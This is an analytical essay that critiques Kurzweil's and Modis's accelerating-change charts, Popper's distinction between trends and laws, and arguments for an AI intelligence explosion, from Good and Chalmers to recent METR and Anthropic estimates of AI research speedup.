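The five popular candidates for hard steps on the way to intelligence, from the origin of life to the origin of humans, came at fairly even intervals of about 0.84 billion years. Kurzweil describes much the same history as a series of events that come closer and closer together toward the present. Both descriptions use real dates but count different events. That choice matters because Kurzweil treats the shrinking intervals as evidence of a law.

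### Feedback

In his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil claims that order increases and that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. This speeding up does not presuppose a goal, since a falling stone speeds up too. The mechanism is positive feedback, in which each stage produces better methods that the next stage uses. Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. By his figures, the computing power a dollar buys took three years to double around 1900, two years around 1950 and about one year around 2000.

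He also estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so the twenty-first century would bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. If the doubling time stayed at ten years, the twentieth century would equal about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the twenty-first about 14,800. Kurzweil's figures are about 20 and 20,000, because he thinks the doubling time is also getting shorter.

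Feedback does not guarantee exponential growth. Suppose the speed of improvement depends on x, the amount of improvement so far. If the speed is proportional to x, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square root of x, because each advance helps a little less than the one before, x grows with the square of the elapsed time and each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is proportional to x², x becomes infinite at a finite date. The shape of the curve depends on how strong the feedback is, which has to be measured.

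### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves exponentially forever. He calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and says that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. As a paradigm nears its limit, investors put money into a successor, which usually already has a small market. Engineers in the 1950s, for example, kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, counts the integrated circuit as the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expects three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

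A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if the steps are regular. If each new technology improves performance tenfold and takes ten years, overall growth is exponential. But if the first takes ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the first four steps take 150 years and the fifth takes another 160, so growth is slower than exponential.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that such a series lies inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) cites Italy's railways, which spread in three waves, and the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which had four phases. But both series had a ceiling from the start, because Italy's land and the number of stable elements are limited, so they don't show how high the ceiling on computing is.

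According to Modis, Kurzweil admits that his exponentials will eventually turn into S-curves, but only after the Singularity. Both men therefore accept that growth has a ceiling but disagree about how high it is. Modis argues that once a trend has serious effects on society, it can grow at most about fourteenfold more. He bases this on American oil production, transistors per chip, and world population. That is a small sample, and he concedes that deciding when the effects became serious is subjective. Kurzweil estimates the ceiling from how much computation matter and energy can support, which is a better method, although physical limits may be far above what anyone can build or afford.

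Early data seldom show whether growth is exponential or will level off in an S-curve. In the standard S-curve, called the logistic, the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. When the logistic has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is about 1 per cent when the logistic is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, 15 per cent at 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at the halfway point. Near the start, the gap is too small to detect with imprecise data.

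### How Modis made the milestones

Modis collected the data for some of the best-known charts in *The Singularity Is Near*, which plot major events from the distant past to recent times. He used fifteen timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, an undated list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class, and Modis's own guesses. He acknowledges the weaknesses of these sources and considers only twelve of the fifteen independent.

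The timelines contained 302 events. Modis sorted them into time intervals that get longer further back in time, and found that the events formed clusters. The peaks of these clusters became his 28 "canonical milestones", which run from the Big Bang to a single milestone for the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated to 1995. Each date is roughly an average for its cluster, so some are odd. The cluster that contains the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago, about 11 million years after the impact.

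To turn the dates into a curve, Modis needed a quantity that rises or falls. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 are equally important. It follows that

ΔC = I / Δt,

where ΔC is the change or complexity that a milestone adds, I is the same constant for every milestone, and Δt is the gap to the next one. For example, 123 years separate the industrial revolution from the milestone of modern physics, radio and the automobile, and 45 years separate the milestone of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor from the internet. The transistor's milestone therefore added 2.7 times as much complexity as the industrial revolution.

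This result follows from the definition, which treats closely spaced milestones as rapid growth in complexity, and not from any measurement of complexity. The definition also makes a milestone's effect depend on later events. If the internet had arrived in 2040 instead of 1995, nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor would count as adding half as much complexity in 1950.

### Why recent events look crowded

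People remember recent events better than distant ones, and this could produce the crowding of milestones near the present even if history had never accelerated. Modis raised the possibility himself in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone in a thousand years would know what either one was.

Suppose a chronicler in the year 2000 picks events from 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, each half as far from the present as the one before. The gaps between events also halve, from 3,200 years down to 100. If she plots each gap against its distance from the present on logarithmic scales, where equal steps mean equal multiples, she gets a straight line. A chronicler in 1500 or in Roman times who followed the same rule would get the same line from different events, and would also conclude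 that history was speeding up toward their own time. The rule gives this result even if important events have always occurred at a constant rate.

Modis's list is close to what this rule would produce. His 28 milestones run from 15.5 billion years to five years before 2000, and each is on average about 2.2 times as far from that date as the next. His sorting method may contribute, because intervals that lengthen with distance from the present tend to merge ancient events and separate recent ones. Combining many timelines does not remove the problem, since their compilers all lived in the twentieth century or later and probably shared the same bias.

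Kurzweil's version of the chart stopped about 30 years before his book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800, and that the same is true of any other date. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument survives him.)

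Kelly's argument works only if each chart-maker picks the events afresh. Someone in 1400 using Modis's list would see milestones crowding together until about 560, Modis's date for the fall of Rome and the invention of zero, and then none for 840 years. That person would hardly have agreed that nothing as important had happened since, and might have added the spread of paper, gunpowder or the Black Death. The crowding is an illusion if later chroniclers left these events out because they were further away in time, rather than because they mattered less than the transistor.

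The historian Henry Adams, an early theorist of acceleration, does not quite fit Kelly's pattern. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how in 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output and later applied it to thought itself. He saw acceleration long before there were computers, which supports the suspicion that people see it in every age. But in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a deadline more than a century away.

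In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis answers his own earlier doubt. He says that the greatest events are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for a major one to have been forgotten. This is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but not to the worry about merging separate events into one milestone. His Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas, and the experimental science of Galileo and Kepler. The printing press and Galileo's telescope are about 160 years apart, more than three times the gap between the transistor's milestone and the internet's.

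### Two curves with different futures

Modis fitted two curves to the complexity that each milestone added. One was an exponential. The other was a bell-shaped curve, which describes the speed of growth along a logistic S-curve. They fitted the past about equally well, though the bell-shaped curve was a little closer to the most recent point. They gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

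| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The growth is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is less than half as long as the last, and even infinitely many gaps add up to a finite time. Modis calculated that milestones would arrive every six days by 2022 and that change would become infinite within another year. The factor of 2.1 is close to the average ratio between the dates on his list, as expected from the halving rule.

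Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. The previous 25 years had brought many smaller developments, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that complexity had reached its maximum and would now decline. He also suggested that the milestone of 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in fields such as AI, robotics and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars.

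Modis supports the expected decline with the example of cream stirred into coffee. The two are easy to describe when they are separate or fully mixed, and hardest to describe in between, so complexity rises and then falls. But this argument applies to closed systems, and Modis says that the milestones describe an open one. Even in a closed system, the example would not determine when complexity peaks.

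In 2025 Modis counted AI as a milestone of the same rank as the internet and dated it to 2023. He also repeated the analysis with 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. He drew them from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he checked and edited. The refitted curve puts the next milestone at about 2050 to 2052.

This revision counts against both forecasts, but more against the exponential one. By Modis's count, the first milestone in the exponential forecast came 14 years late, and the other four have not come. The first in the logistic forecast came ten years early. The 28 years between the internet and AI are the shortest gap on his list, so by his own measure change was still accelerating. The logistic forecast had also predicted a shorter gap, but one of 38 years.

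Modis's estimate of when change peaks has also moved. In 2012 he put the highest rate of change in the mid-1990s, and in 2025 he put it at about the present. Kelly complains that the Singularity is always near, and a similar complaint applies to Modis, whose peak has so far stayed close to the time of writing.

Neither side fixed in advance what would count as a milestone. In 2012 Modis used Facebook as his example of something people overrate because it is recent, but in his 2025 list he put social media in the same milestone as AI. Counting smartphones, gene editing and AI separately would bring the record closer to the exponential, while rating AI as less important than nuclear energy would bring it closer to the logistic.

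Modis's record with other S-curves is also mixed. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the United States, and the figures for the next several years followed his curve closely. His forecasts for the internet were much worse. In 2005 he concluded that its rapid growth was over, and in 2012 he repeated the argument. He argued that use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would level off at 33 per cent in the rest of the world. The number of users worldwide roughly tripled between 2005 and 2015. By the mid-2020s more than nine in ten Americans and about two thirds of all people were online, so use in the rest of the world must have risen far above 33 per cent.

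He had allowed for a new S-curve after a decade of slow growth. But that decade did not occur, and he himself criticises Kurzweil for adding another curve when the first one fails.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil told Drum that nobody can validly extend the line on the milestone chart, because its time axis is logarithmic and cannot continue into the future. Kurzweil (2006) repeats the point to Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. In his view, a straight line is worth extending only if it plots the logarithm of a quantity, such as computing power per dollar, against ordinary time. Even then, one has to make sure that the paradigms needed to continue the trend are available and "will not saturate".

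He also says that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinite growth. The distinction matters because an exponential never becomes infinite. The historian Michael Bess misses this distinction in *Appendix L*, where he tries to reduce Kurzweil's reasoning to absurdity. Bess starts from the claim that the twentieth century's progress equalled 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He then supposes that the same amount takes 14 years, then another seven, "and so on". If every interval were half the previous one, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit.

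Kurzweil agrees with Kelly that an exponential curve has no special point, but he answers that the level it has reached still matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic scale but affected the world far more.

These replies are sound, but they leave the milestone charts with little to contribute. If the charts show only that change accelerated in the past, they cannot date the Singularity, and the recency objection casts doubt on the past acceleration too. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 and finds that the date seems to rest largely on extrapolating computer hardware and guessing how much computation it would take to transform society.

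Kurzweil's own figure for progress is also hard to reconcile with the missing milestones. If the rate at which milestones arrive doubles every decade, and one milestone's worth of change occurred between 1950 and 1995, as on Modis's list, then the next five should have arrived in about 2005, 2010, 2015, 2018 and 2020. That is nearly the forecast Kurzweil calls invalid. Extended backwards, the same rule gives less than a twentieth of a milestone for all of history before 1950.

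Kurzweil can avoid the second result because he thinks the doubling time was longer in the past. He can avoid the first by counting smaller events, and he describes mobile phones and the web as major paradigm shifts. But the events on a list that starts with the origin of life and ends with the mobile phone are not equally important, so they would grow closer together partly because the standard for including them had fallen.

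### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that people who claim to have discovered the direction of history usually mistake a trend for a law. A trend depends on conditions that may not last, so it can end within a decade even after thousands of years. Popper used population growth as his example. The world's percentage growth rate was then rising each year, but it peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

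He also argued that the evolution of life is a single historical process. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, cannot predict that it will become a butterfly unless they have seen other caterpillars do so or understand how caterpillars develop. In the same way, we cannot predict what comes next just by observing the only history we have, even if it has accelerated for four billion years.

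In *Googling the Future*, Horner similarly accuses Kurzweil of mistaking something that may be temporary, local and limited for a metaphysical principle. Horner also accuses him of disregarding limiting factors, which is too harsh, since Kurzweil discusses the physical limits of computing at length. Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks it likely that technology will carry humanity into a "posthuman" condition, but only if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Bostrom's claim is conditional in the way Popper required.

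Popper thought trends could be explained. If someone could state all the conditions on which a trend depends, the result would be a law that a trend of that kind will occur wherever those conditions hold. Feedback and replacement are Kurzweil's best candidates for such conditions. His law could then be that performance will grow exponentially if each improvement makes the next proportionally easier, if a successor with as much room to grow is ready whenever a method nears its limit, and if people keep paying for the work.

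This has the right form, but the condition about successors is the weak one because it nearly restates the conclusion. If we learn that a successor was good enough only by seeing that growth continued, the law can never fail. The law becomes informative when someone can check the condition beforehand. Kurzweil does offer a sign to look for, which is that the next technology already works in a small market, as the transistor did in 1960.

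The sign is not always reliable. A reader commenting on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976. Concorde was a working successor to slower airliners and had a small market, but it did not replace them, and airlines eventually retired it. Another commenter replies that engineers could probably build a faster airliner but that nobody would buy it. In that case the trend ended for lack of buyers, even though feedback and a successor were present.

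For computing, Kurzweil names the quantity that is growing, the physical limits on it and the technologies that might come next, so people can judge whether the conditions for growth are likely to hold. He does not do this for the whole series from cells to computers. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers because they did the same job better. Brains did not replace DNA, which still builds every brain, and computers have not replaced brains. Nor has anyone identified a single quantity that levelled off in cells and then began to grow again in nervous systems, as a series of S-curves would require.

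## From long-run trends to an intelligence explosion

Nobody has found a single quantity that grows all the way from cells to computers, so a forecast of superhuman machines needs other support. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mixed together three separate ideas about the Singularity, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion.

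Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the Accelerating Change school, which holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past underestimate how much will change. The Event Horizon school holds, following Vernor Vinge, that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind. The Intelligence Explosion school, which Yudkowsky credited to I. J. Good and supported himself, holds that smarter minds would be better at creating even smarter ones.

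These modest claims support one another, but each school also makes a bolder claim, and the bolder claims conflict. For Accelerating Change, it is that smooth curves let us date future inventions fairly precisely. For Event Horizon, it is that nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds. For Intelligence Explosion, it is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Someone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099 contradicts the other two claims, because he predicts what superhuman minds will do and assumes they will do it at the pace of human engineers.

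The Event Horizon concerns what we could know about superhuman minds, and gives no reason to expect them. People who expect such minds rely on extrapolation, on recursion (machines that design better machines), or on Yudkowsky's argument about the history of optimization.

### Extending the curve

Kurzweil and Moravec argue roughly as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century.
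2. It will keep growing like this for several more decades.
3. Once computers have as much computing power as a brain, people will soon find software that makes them as intelligent.
4. So machines will match human intelligence, and as the growth will not stop at our level, they will pass it.

In 1998 Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from that of the retina, which detects edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to do similar work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he concluded that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

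The premise about the past century describes a trend, but the premise about the coming decades depends on something closer to a law, because the growth will continue only while its conditions hold, such as willing buyers and workable new kinds of chip. The premise about software does not follow from any hardware curve, though more computing power makes it easier to try out ideas. No premise depends on a final goal or on any history before 1900, so the argument would be just as strong if Kurzweil's account of the six epochs were entirely wrong.

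Kurzweil also expects a less abrupt change than "explosion" suggests, with human and machine intelligence merging without a sudden break. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) distinguishes this scenario, in which people amplify their own intelligence, from one in which separate machines outstrip them. He thinks confusing the two has caused endless trouble, because people usually hope for the first and fear the second.

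According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects a discontinuity. Chaisson measures the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, and applies this measure to galaxies, living things and aeroplanes alike. He sees no reason why the next step should matter more than earlier ones. One can therefore accept a trend that spans as much time as Kurzweil's without expecting an intelligence explosion.

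### Machines that design better machines

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not mention evolution or the cosmos, and if it works, it would work just as well if life had never shown any trend.

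The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as people, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than any person, soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, meaning machines as far above us as we are above mice, soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
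4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The clause makes the argument conditional, so a worldwide ban on AI research would not refute it. If every failure counted as a defeater, no failure could refute the argument, but Chalmers's definition excludes the case where well-equipped researchers keep trying and cannot create such systems. In that case, the premise would be false.

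Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Observer selection weakens this argument, but the argument does not require that evolution was heading for intelligence. The second premise depends on how people build AI. If they use what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve, a somewhat better version should give AI+. Human reproduction creates intelligent beings but is not extendible in this sense, because parents cannot make cleverer children just by having more of them.

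The third premise needs a law, and Chalmers proposes a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, intelligence has grown nearly elevenfold. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

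Chalmers also describes a speed explosion, in which machines get faster without getting cleverer. If machines with human-level intelligence take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but physical limits would end the process first.

None of this requires a final end, but it does require ordinary goals, because somebody has to want better machines. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge claimed to be more certain that the Singularity would happen than about how it would. Ten years later he named three mechanisms that might bring it about: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition for the advantages that superhuman machines would give their owners. The competition gave him a reason to think somebody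 would want better machines.

### Evolution, brains and minds that rewrite themselves

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson. He drew on the history of life, but in a very different way from Kurzweil. His argument can be put like this:

1. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes, which means that they produce results that would be extremely rare by chance.
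2. When brains took over part of the work from natural selection, change became enormously faster, because brains search for solutions in a different way.
3. Neither process has been able to redesign itself much. Selection still works mostly by mutation and differences in reproduction, and people cannot edit the basic design of their brains.
4. An AI could redesign the process by which it thinks.
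5. So the arrival of such an AI will probably change the pace again, by at least as much.

Yudkowsky measured optimization in bits, using the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. Functional information uses the same formula, and both measures need a ranking of outcomes. For natural selection, the ranking is by reproductive success, so the argument requires selected functions but does not require selection to have a goal.

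Extrapolation assumes that the curve continues, whereas Yudkowsky argues from the past that curves break when a new kind of optimizer appears. But the past contains only one clear case, the change from selection to brains, which is hardly enough to establish a trend. His argument depends mostly on the premise that an AI could redesign its own thinking. That premise is a claim about causes, and its plausibility does not depend on how long ago life began.

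In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky examined the returns on what he called cognitive reinvestment, including those from natural selection's improvements to our ancestors' brains. Those brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, growth should have slowed sharply, but it apparently did not. This evidence is interesting, but it comes from the one lineage that led to us, and he devoted a section to the bias this causes. Also, steps that are easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers, or the reverse.

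### What decides whether growth explodes

A simple model shows what the believers in an explosion and their critics disagree about. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, and suppose that they do the research that improves them. Then

dI/dt = c × Iʳ,

where dI/dt is the speed of improvement, c sets the initial pace, and r says how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. If c is 0.1 a year and I starts at 1, the results are:

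| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

As with Kurzweil's feedback loops, growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1. Below 1 growth is slower, and above 1 intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. No real machine can be infinitely intelligent, so the model must fail before then.

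In the first five years the three columns are hard to tell apart. The growth curves for values of r close to 1 stay close together for much longer. After 20 years, r = 0.9 gives 6.2 and r = 1.1 gives 9.3, although the first never explodes and the second becomes infinite after a century. So an r above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a sudden takeoff.

Chalmers's argument does not need r to be above 1. If every generation takes the same time and gains the same percentage, r is 1, and exponential growth will eventually reach AI++. The bold version of the Intelligence Explosion, in which each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, requires feedback that more than offsets the growing difficulty of improving further.

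We cannot infer r from billions of years of history, because r describes machines that improve machines. In biological evolution, cleverer animals did not mutate more usefully or design their own offspring. In the history of technology so far, people did the designing, and their brains stayed much the same while the number of engineers and their budgets grew. An exponent fitted to a curve through both periods, such as one of the milestone charts, would describe a mixture of mechanisms that does not include machines improving machines.

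The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a test gives a machine another ten points each time its capability doubles. Exponential growth in capability then produces linear growth in test scores, which corresponds to r = 0. A claim that intelligence will or will not grow explosively is therefore incomplete without a measure of intelligence.

### Hanson's growth modes

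Hanson also extrapolated from the past, but he used changes in the growth rate instead of a single curve. In a 2000 paper he described the growth of human output as a series of exponential modes. By his estimates, output doubled about every 220,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years in farming societies, and it doubles about every 15 years in an industrial economy. Farming made growth roughly 240 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. If another change of mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double in three weeks to three months.

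Hanson thought the most likely cause of the change he forecast was software copies of particular human brains, which firms could reproduce cheaply and put to work. The forecast does not require machines that design better machines.

Two transitions are a very small sample, and the figures for hunter-gatherers are largely guesses based on population estimates. Past transitions also don't show that there must be another. Hanson could reply that the record at least refutes the assumption, made in most long-range economic forecasts, that growth rates never change much. That seems right, but it shows only that a new growth mode is possible.

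In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms copy and trade, so growth would speed up across the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull far ahead, because an AI could apply its discoveries to itself without waiting for anyone else. Both eventually expected very fast change, but they disagreed mainly about how widely it would be spread, which the value of r alone doesn't determine.

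### Thorstad's objections

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for it. He also argued that growth is likely to slow because the easy discoveries come first, so later advances tend to take more research effort, and because research may run into bottlenecks or physical limits.

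Bottlenecks can limit progress even if machines become very capable. If machines did nine tenths of the research instantly but people still did the remaining tenth at the old speed, progress would be only ten times faster. Supporters of the intelligence explosion idea can answer that this would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which many people would call an explosion. Physical limits mean that growth must stop somewhere, but it could stop far above the human level.

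Thorstad also pointed to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement. The reply is that whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against its original version grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

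His objection to Chalmers's proportionality thesis is stronger. People design better machines than mice do, but we cannot infer from this whether a machine twice as intelligent as the best engineer would be twice as good at designing machines or only slightly better. His objections are reasons to expect a lower r, but they do not show that r is below 1, which depends on both how strong the feedback is and how fast research gets harder.

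### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in their capabilities. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first found the horizon doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

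According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three collections of very different tasks on one scale. One has 66 small steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which experts can make progress within eight hours. The 50% success standard makes the models look more capable than a stricter one would. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. There are also few long tasks, and in May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, which is now largely too easy for the newest models.

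An r above 1 would produce a shrinking doubling time, but there are other explanations. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, and predicts that the pace will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of computing. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. With inputs growing that fast, capability could accelerate for a while even if machines contributed nothing to research.

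### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Past discoveries affect the pace of new ones directly, usually slowing it because the remaining problems are harder. They also affect it indirectly, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The total elasticity is equivalent to r, so progress accelerates without more staff or chips only if this total exceeds 1.

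Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent more efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent directly and also makes models 0.5 per cent more capable. If 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, the indirect effect adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent. The total is 0.8 per cent, and the growth rate falls over time. If 1 per cent more capability instead speeds up discovery by 1.6 per cent, the total is 1.2 per cent and the growth rate rises.

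Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. A machine could design better machines without starting an explosion if each improvement made the next one hard enough. Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration could be short-lived. If training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one, then even reducing that part's cost to nothing would only double total efficiency. AI might also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work, since algorithms are easy to test.

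They then estimate how strong the feedback must be to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at 9 per cent and about 4 at 15 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

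The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9 to 15 per cent requires less than a doubling. Two estimates from the same month that differ this much suggest that nobody knows the value very well. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

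*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead, to research done entirely by machines. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their reasoning. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Since AI systems can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and years of progress might then take months. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this.

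This is compatible with what Cunningham and colleagues found, because feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough once machines do all the work. But millions of extra researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster if they had to share the same computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

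Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two possible feedback loops to the software one. In the first, AI designs better chips, and in the second, it also automates the factories that make them. Both would be slower than the software loop because factories take longer to build than models take to train, but they could keep progress accelerating if software alone could not. They would also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments.

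### A look inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how much of its work AI now does. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding agent appeared. According to GovAI, AI systems completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, compared with 1 per cent five months earlier.

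These are shares of work, which don't show how much faster the work goes. A company could automate most of its easy tasks and still wait just as long for the hard ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version, which METR later read, was less definite. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, and it called a higher figure plausible.

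METR, an outside organisation, later published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The main result, as reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

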